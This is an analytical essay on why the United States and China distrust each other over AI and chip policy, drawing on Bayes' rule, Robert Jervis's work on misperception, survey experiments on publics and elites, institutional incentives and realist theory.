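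Supporters of arms control can point to the 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The two governments distrusted each other deeply, but inspectors could visit the factories and watch soldiers destroy the missiles. Distrust alone therefore does not make arms control impossible, but it does mean that compliance has to be verifiable, and AI, like biological weapons, is harder to verify than missiles. The large data centres used to train frontier models are easier to count than the models, so many verification proposals focus on chips. But inspectors in a data centre could learn valuable commercial and military secrets, and Beijing would be wary of any scheme that put American monitors or tracking devices near its computers.

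The military understanding that Bessent described would be hard to verify, because satellites could not detect whether an officer weighs a machine's recommendation or always accepts it. An army can have an officer approve every target and still leave the decision to the machine, if the officer has only four seconds for each one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than their opponents, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on its recommendations. American commanders would face the same pressure.

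These objections are strong against a treaty that asks one country to give up a capability because the other has promised to do the same, but much weaker against an incident line. If China ignored the line, the United States would lose little beyond any information it had already passed on. Opponents can fairly reply that officials may become attached to a dialogue and overlook bad behaviour to keep it going, or that a small agreement will create pressure for a larger and riskier one. In the autumn of 2026, however, the United States restricted rented chips a few days before one of the meetings the dialogue was supposed to serve, which gives little support to the first worry.

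## Why the same act confirms opposite beliefs

Chinese officials objected when the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 chip to China, and again when it allowed the sales. Some American officials reasoned similarly about Chinese models, treating both DeepSeek's success and the evidence of copying as parts of a bid for leadership. Americans distrusted Beijing both for not answering the phone in a crisis and for proposing an international AI organisation.

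Each of these acts had at least two plausible motives, and outsiders could not see which was real, so officials relied on what they already believed about the other government. They had little choice, because nobody can interpret a chip sale without some idea of why governments sell chips. But there is a limit to how much old beliefs should shape the interpretation of new facts, and simple arithmetic shows where it is.

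### Bayes' rule and a chip sale

Bayes' rule, named after an eighteenth-century English clergyman, describes how much a new fact should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of a claim gives it odds of 4 to 1, because 80 is four times 20. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an act if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the rival explanation is true. A ratio above 1 strengthens belief in the first explanation, and a ratio below 1 weakens it.

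A hypothetical Chinese analyst is 80 per cent sure that the United States wants to contain China, then learns that Washington has approved a sale of AI chips. (All the numbers here are illustrative.) The analyst thinks a government that wanted containment might still approve the sale to keep China dependent, and puts the chance of approval at 50 per cent if the government has that aim and 60 per cent if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 50 divided by 60, or about 0.83, so the odds of containment fall from 4 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1, and the analyst is still 77 per cent sure.

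A colleague starts out 30 per cent sure that the aim is containment. The colleague puts the chance that a government bent on containment would sell such chips at 10 per cent, against 60 per cent for a government with other aims. The ratio is one-sixth, so the colleague's belief in containment falls to about 7 per cent. The two analysts began 50 percentage points apart and ended 70 apart, although both saw the same sale and neither made a mistake in the arithmetic.

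They moved by different amounts mostly because they disagree about what containment would look like. If the first analyst had used the colleague's likelihoods, belief in containment would have dropped from 80 to 40 per cent. With the analyst's own likelihoods, it would take eight such sales in a row to bring it below half, and by late 2026 the Trump administration had made two decisions of this kind, on the H20 and the H200. Someone who thought containment was mainly meant to keep China dependent might consider a sale more likely under containment than without it, and would then become surer of containment after seeing one.

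If an analyst thinks every American act is equally likely whether or not the United States is trying to contain China, the likelihood ratio is always 1, and no act can change the analyst's belief, even if it is wrong. The belief can seem strong to the analyst because no news ever counts against it.

Under this rule, Chinese officials could not reasonably count both the H20 ban and the H20 sale, taken by themselves, as evidence of containment. If the United States is more likely to ban the chip when it is pursuing containment, it must be less likely to allow the sale, because the chances of the two outcomes add up to 100 per cent either way. Chinese officials could still reasonably dislike both decisions, since either might harm China. What US officials say about a decision is also separate evidence, and Howard Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" gave Chinese officials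 a good reason to think worse of the sales.

### Jervis on misperception

In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), the American political scientist Robert Jervis hypothesized that decision-makers fit new information to the theories they already hold, and do so more when the information is ambiguous and when they are confident in the theory. This was the basic idea among many that he carried into his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, the best-known account of how leaders misread each other. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026) retells one of the book's examples. During a truce in the Vietnam War in 1967, American officials took the presence of North Vietnamese forces in the south as evidence of aggressive intentions. They did not consider that the troops and supplies the United States was adding at the time might look the same to the other side.

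Jervis thought it could be rational to interpret new evidence to fit an existing belief. A scientist who gave up a good theory at the first odd result would make no progress, and a statesman also has to allow for deliberate deception. Jervis pointed out that Winston Churchill and Neville Chamberlain both interpreted each Nazi action to fit their existing views of Hitler, and the main difference was that Churchill's view was correct. But Jervis also thought that scholars and leaders err more often by clinging to an established view than by giving it up too easily.

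People also tend to forget that evidence for their own theory may fit another one equally well. In 1940 the British detected German ships heading towards Norway. They expected the ships to try to break out into the Atlantic, and took the course as confirmation. But the ships were on their way to invade Norway, and the first part of that route was the same. Chinese spending on AI raises the same problem, since it fits a fear of depending on the United States as well as a wish to overtake it.

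Leaders also tend to see a rival as more unified and deliberate than it is. They know the confusion and bargaining behind their own government's decisions but see only the results of the rival's decisions. In the late 1880s, German and American agents in Samoa behaved provocatively while their governments were trying to settle a dispute over the islands. Each government assumed that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy, so both became more suspicious.

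People who mean no harm tend to assume that others can see this. Jervis thought people were especially likely to make this mistake after long preparation, because those who have spent months on a plan know what pattern to look for in it. An American official who has sat through many meetings on which chips to leave off a control list may think the list is obviously restrained, but an engineer in Shenzhen who never saw the longer drafts knows only that it has grown again.

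Jervis thought leaders overestimated hostility more often than they underestimated it. But he did not conclude that they should simply trust each other more, because failing to recognise a real aggressor, even if less likely, may do more harm than a needless arms race.

### Experiments on the two publics

Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested some of these ideas in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), a survey experiment in China and the United States. They used two imagined confrontations, one in the South China Sea and one in Hawaii, so that each country's forces were close to home in one of them. Abbe reports that people in both countries attributed defensive motives to their own side and offensive motives to the other. Chinese respondents viewed American intentions much more negatively than Americans viewed Chinese intentions.

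The experimenters asked some respondents to think about the other side's perceptions before they answered. This increased Americans' support for matching a Chinese step towards de-escalation, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate when the United States backed down, because they saw the concession as weakness. The result makes sense if people use their existing beliefs to imagine someone else's thoughts. A person who believes that American planners want to dominate Asia will assume that motive even when trying hard to think like one.

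If the finding holds more widely, it counts against Lieberthal and Wang's hope that a better understanding of the other side's fears would reduce distrust. But *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a reanalysis of survey and experimental data from the two countries, found that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation, while nationalism consistently went with hawkish views. The effect of perspective-taking may therefore depend on how researchers analyse the answers or on whom they ask.

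The data for the 2024 article also date from 2016, before the two governments turned to open rivalry. Abbe cites Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans who saw China as an enemy peaked at 42 per cent in 2024, and suspects that Americans might now respond more like the Chinese did. American opinion has softened a little since. In 2026, 27 per cent had a favourable view of China, up from 14 per cent in 2023, but 71 per cent still had an unfavourable one.

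More recently, Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel experiments in the two countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to consider four things that scholars expect to calm a security dilemma: trade between the countries, nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive arms, and the possibility that each side is reacting to the other. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat.

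The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity* (2026), a survey of 2,506 Chinese people between October 2025 and January 2026, found that 73 per cent saw the United States as a threat to China's national security. Respondents also saw the areas of greatest threat, including trade and technological innovation, as those where the two countries had most to gain from each other.

### What changes when the respondents are elites

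All of these findings concern the public, but officials are the ones who approve chip exports and draft security advisories. They know more, have careers at stake, and see intelligence that the public doesn't. There is still some reason to think the findings apply to them. In 2022 Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results, each from giving the same treatment to political elites and ordinary citizens, and concluded that political scientists had overstated how differently the two groups make decisions. But this evidence is about elites in general, and it doesn't show how a Politburo member would respond to a question about the South China Sea.

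Surveys of Chinese elites are rare. The Carnegie Endowment and the China Strategic Culture Promotion Association ran one as part of a joint project on elites and publics in both countries (Swaine, Odell and colleagues, 2013, *U.S.-China Security Perceptions Survey*). The elites included officials, scholars, business leaders, military experts and people in the media. A clear majority of the Chinese elites saw the United States as a competitor, compared with 45 per cent of the Chinese public (He, Dawson and Zhao, 2013, *China,US consider the other side a rival*). Only about 15 per cent of the American public, 12 per cent of the Chinese public and 2 per cent of the American government elites called the other country an enemy (He and Dawson, 2013, *US, China not enemies, report says*).

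Swaine and colleagues still found little strategic trust. Their figures support Lieberthal's claim, from about the same time, that most American decision-makers did not think the relationship was doomed. The figures are now useful mainly as history, because they describe officials from before the trade war and the chip controls. A later Carnegie Endowment (2015) analysis of elite and public surveys in the two countries found that people who thought their own country exceptionally good did not necessarily think badly of the other, so national pride alone does not explain the distrust well.

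The best recent evidence on elites covers only Americans. *The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston, 2026) reports a December 2022 survey of 255 policymakers, 231 think-tank researchers, 789 academics and 1,931 members of the public. The policymakers had held fairly senior posts under George W. Bush or Obama, or in Trump's first term. Respondents rated from 0 to 6 how much China's Belt and Road Initiative threatened the United States. On average, policymakers rated the threat 0.82 to 1.07 points higher than the other groups did, and Republican policymakers rated it about a point higher than Democratic ones.

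Lin and Ralston also tested whether China could reassure these people. Respondents read that China's foreign minister had called worries about the initiative in Africa overstated. Some then read that China was waiving or restructuring African debts, others that everyone could gain from the projects, and others that it was unfair to criticise China for investing as Americans do. Reading about debt relief lowered the think-tank researchers' sense of threat by half a point, and the message about mutual gains had a similar effect on several groups of experts, including security specialists. None of the messages reassured the policymakers as a group. The appeal to fairness made them feel slightly more threatened, by about 0.23 points, and had the same effect on the public.

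The survey did not cover AI, but its finding on fairness may apply there too. China's commerce ministry answered the distillation accusations by alleging double standards. If American officials reacted as the policymakers in the survey did, the allegation probably made them more suspicious. Lin and Ralston think Americans may hear a demand for fairness as a demand for equal status, which the United States has not yet accepted.

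The policymakers may have had good reasons for discounting what they read. A foreign minister can easily make an insincere statement, and a former official may know of intelligence on Chinese ports that an academic does not. Their scores show that they were harder to persuade, but do not establish whether they were wrong.

Officials also decide in groups, which may not correct individual mistakes. In a large experiment published in 2025, Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes found that groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and then changed their minds less when new information arrived. In an earlier set of experiments, Kertzer and others found that groups were just as prone as individuals to biases that favour hawkish choices, and that more diverse groups did no better. The National Security Council may therefore be less likely than a lone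 analyst to revise its first impression of a Chinese offer.

### Misperception as an explanation

If the errors Jervis describes were the main cause of US-China distrust, each government would be less hostile than the other believes. The American reading of Chinese AI models fits this explanation best. Several competing companies had used the same shortcut, and some people in Washington saw a Communist Party campaign. The belief that China is racing to superintelligence is another likely example.

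Misperception does not necessarily fade as a country becomes more secure. *The Damocles Delusion* argues that feeling powerful makes people see more threats. It draws on experiments and on American documents from the Cold War. In the documents, a greater sense of American power was associated with a greater sense of threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. This could help explain why, in Wang's account, Chinese elites worried more about the United States as they grew more confident after 2008.

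Misperception is a poor explanation of the quarrel over chips. Jake Sullivan had said the United States aimed for the largest possible lead, so a Chinese official who concluded that Washington wanted to hold back China's chip industry had understood the policy quite well. The official may still have been wrong to think that Washington wanted to hold back everything else.

Jervis complained that writers who blamed the Cold War on a spiral of mutual fear had mostly assumed, with little evidence, that the Soviet Union wanted to keep the status quo. Psychology can show that people would have seen hostility whether or not it was there, but it can't show that there was none.

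### Institutions that gain from threat

Distrust may also last because some people benefit from it. In *Security Dilemma Sensibility And China*, Jackson blames the national security bureaucracies of both countries for encouraging mistrust and hawkish policies. A frightening rival helps a navy get ships, a legislator get attention and a chip company get subsidies. This doesn't require anyone to lie, because an agency whose job is to find threats will hire and promote people who are good at finding them.

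Training may have a similar effect. Jervis described an experiment in which advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. In Lin and Ralston's survey, think-tank researchers who specialised in security rated the Chinese threat about half a point higher than their colleagues, while specialists in East Asia rated it lower than non-specialists. But people who were already worried may have chosen to study security, and neither result shows that anyone exaggerated for gain.

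Among the AI cases, this explanation best fits the timing of the November 2026 rule on rented chips, because several officials stood to gain from looking tough while Congress was complaining about chips reaching China. The Chinese regulator's warnings about the H20 are similar, since they also helped Huawei.

The explanation fits the American doubts about AI talks worst. Trump said that China wanted to slow American progress, even though he had overruled the security establishment to sell China chips and had little to gain from a hostile relationship with Xi. The explanation also fits the chip sales poorly, because officials hurried to approve them. Defenders can reply that Nvidia lobbied for the sales and had a strong interest in them. But once the explanation includes every lobby, whether it profits from fear or from trade, it can account for any decision. It then has the same defect as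 a theory of containment that fits both a ban and a sale.

### A real conflict of interests

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the balance of power, think the distrust may be accurate. John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago, the best-known supporter of this view, argues that states have no higher authority to protect them and can't be sure what other states intend. A state is therefore safest when it is the strongest power in its own region and no rival dominates another. On this account, China will try to push the United States out of Asia, and the United States will try to stop it. China's accusation of containment and the American accusation of displacement would then both be broadly true, even if neither country's leaders bear the other ill will.

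Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, distinguishes greedy states, which others should deter, from insecure ones, which are harder to deal with because a show of strength can make them more afraid. Mearsheimer's theory largely removes this distinction. If he is right, a frightened state will also seek dominance, so a rival gains little by working out which kind it faces.

The controls on chipmaking equipment and memory are the best AI example for the view that the two governments' goals conflict, and that distrust is not the only problem. The United States can't keep the largest possible lead while China catches up, and China can't free itself of American technology while the United States still controls the machines China needs. Complete honesty between the two governments would not remove this conflict, and might only make it clearer to both.

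The history of trade fits Mearsheimer's theory less well. For decades American companies and governments helped China grow, which a state following his logic would not have done. He has called that policy a serious blunder. If he is right, his theory is a better guide to what states should do than to what they will do. The decision to sell the H200 to China raises the same doubt about the theory's predictions.

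The channel for reporting incidents is the hardest of the AI cases for realists to explain. They accept that rivals can cooperate to avoid an accidental war, but conflicting interests do not explain why each side suspects an offer that would help both.

That suspicion may come from disputes in which the conflict is real. A Chinese official who watched the United States restrict chipmaking machines had good reason to become more confident that it wanted to hold China back. But for an American proposal to set up an emergency phone line, the likelihood ratio should be close to 1, because even a rival that wanted to hold China back would want to avoid an accidental war. The proposal is almost no new evidence of containment, though to an official who already suspects it, the proposal may well feel like more of the same.
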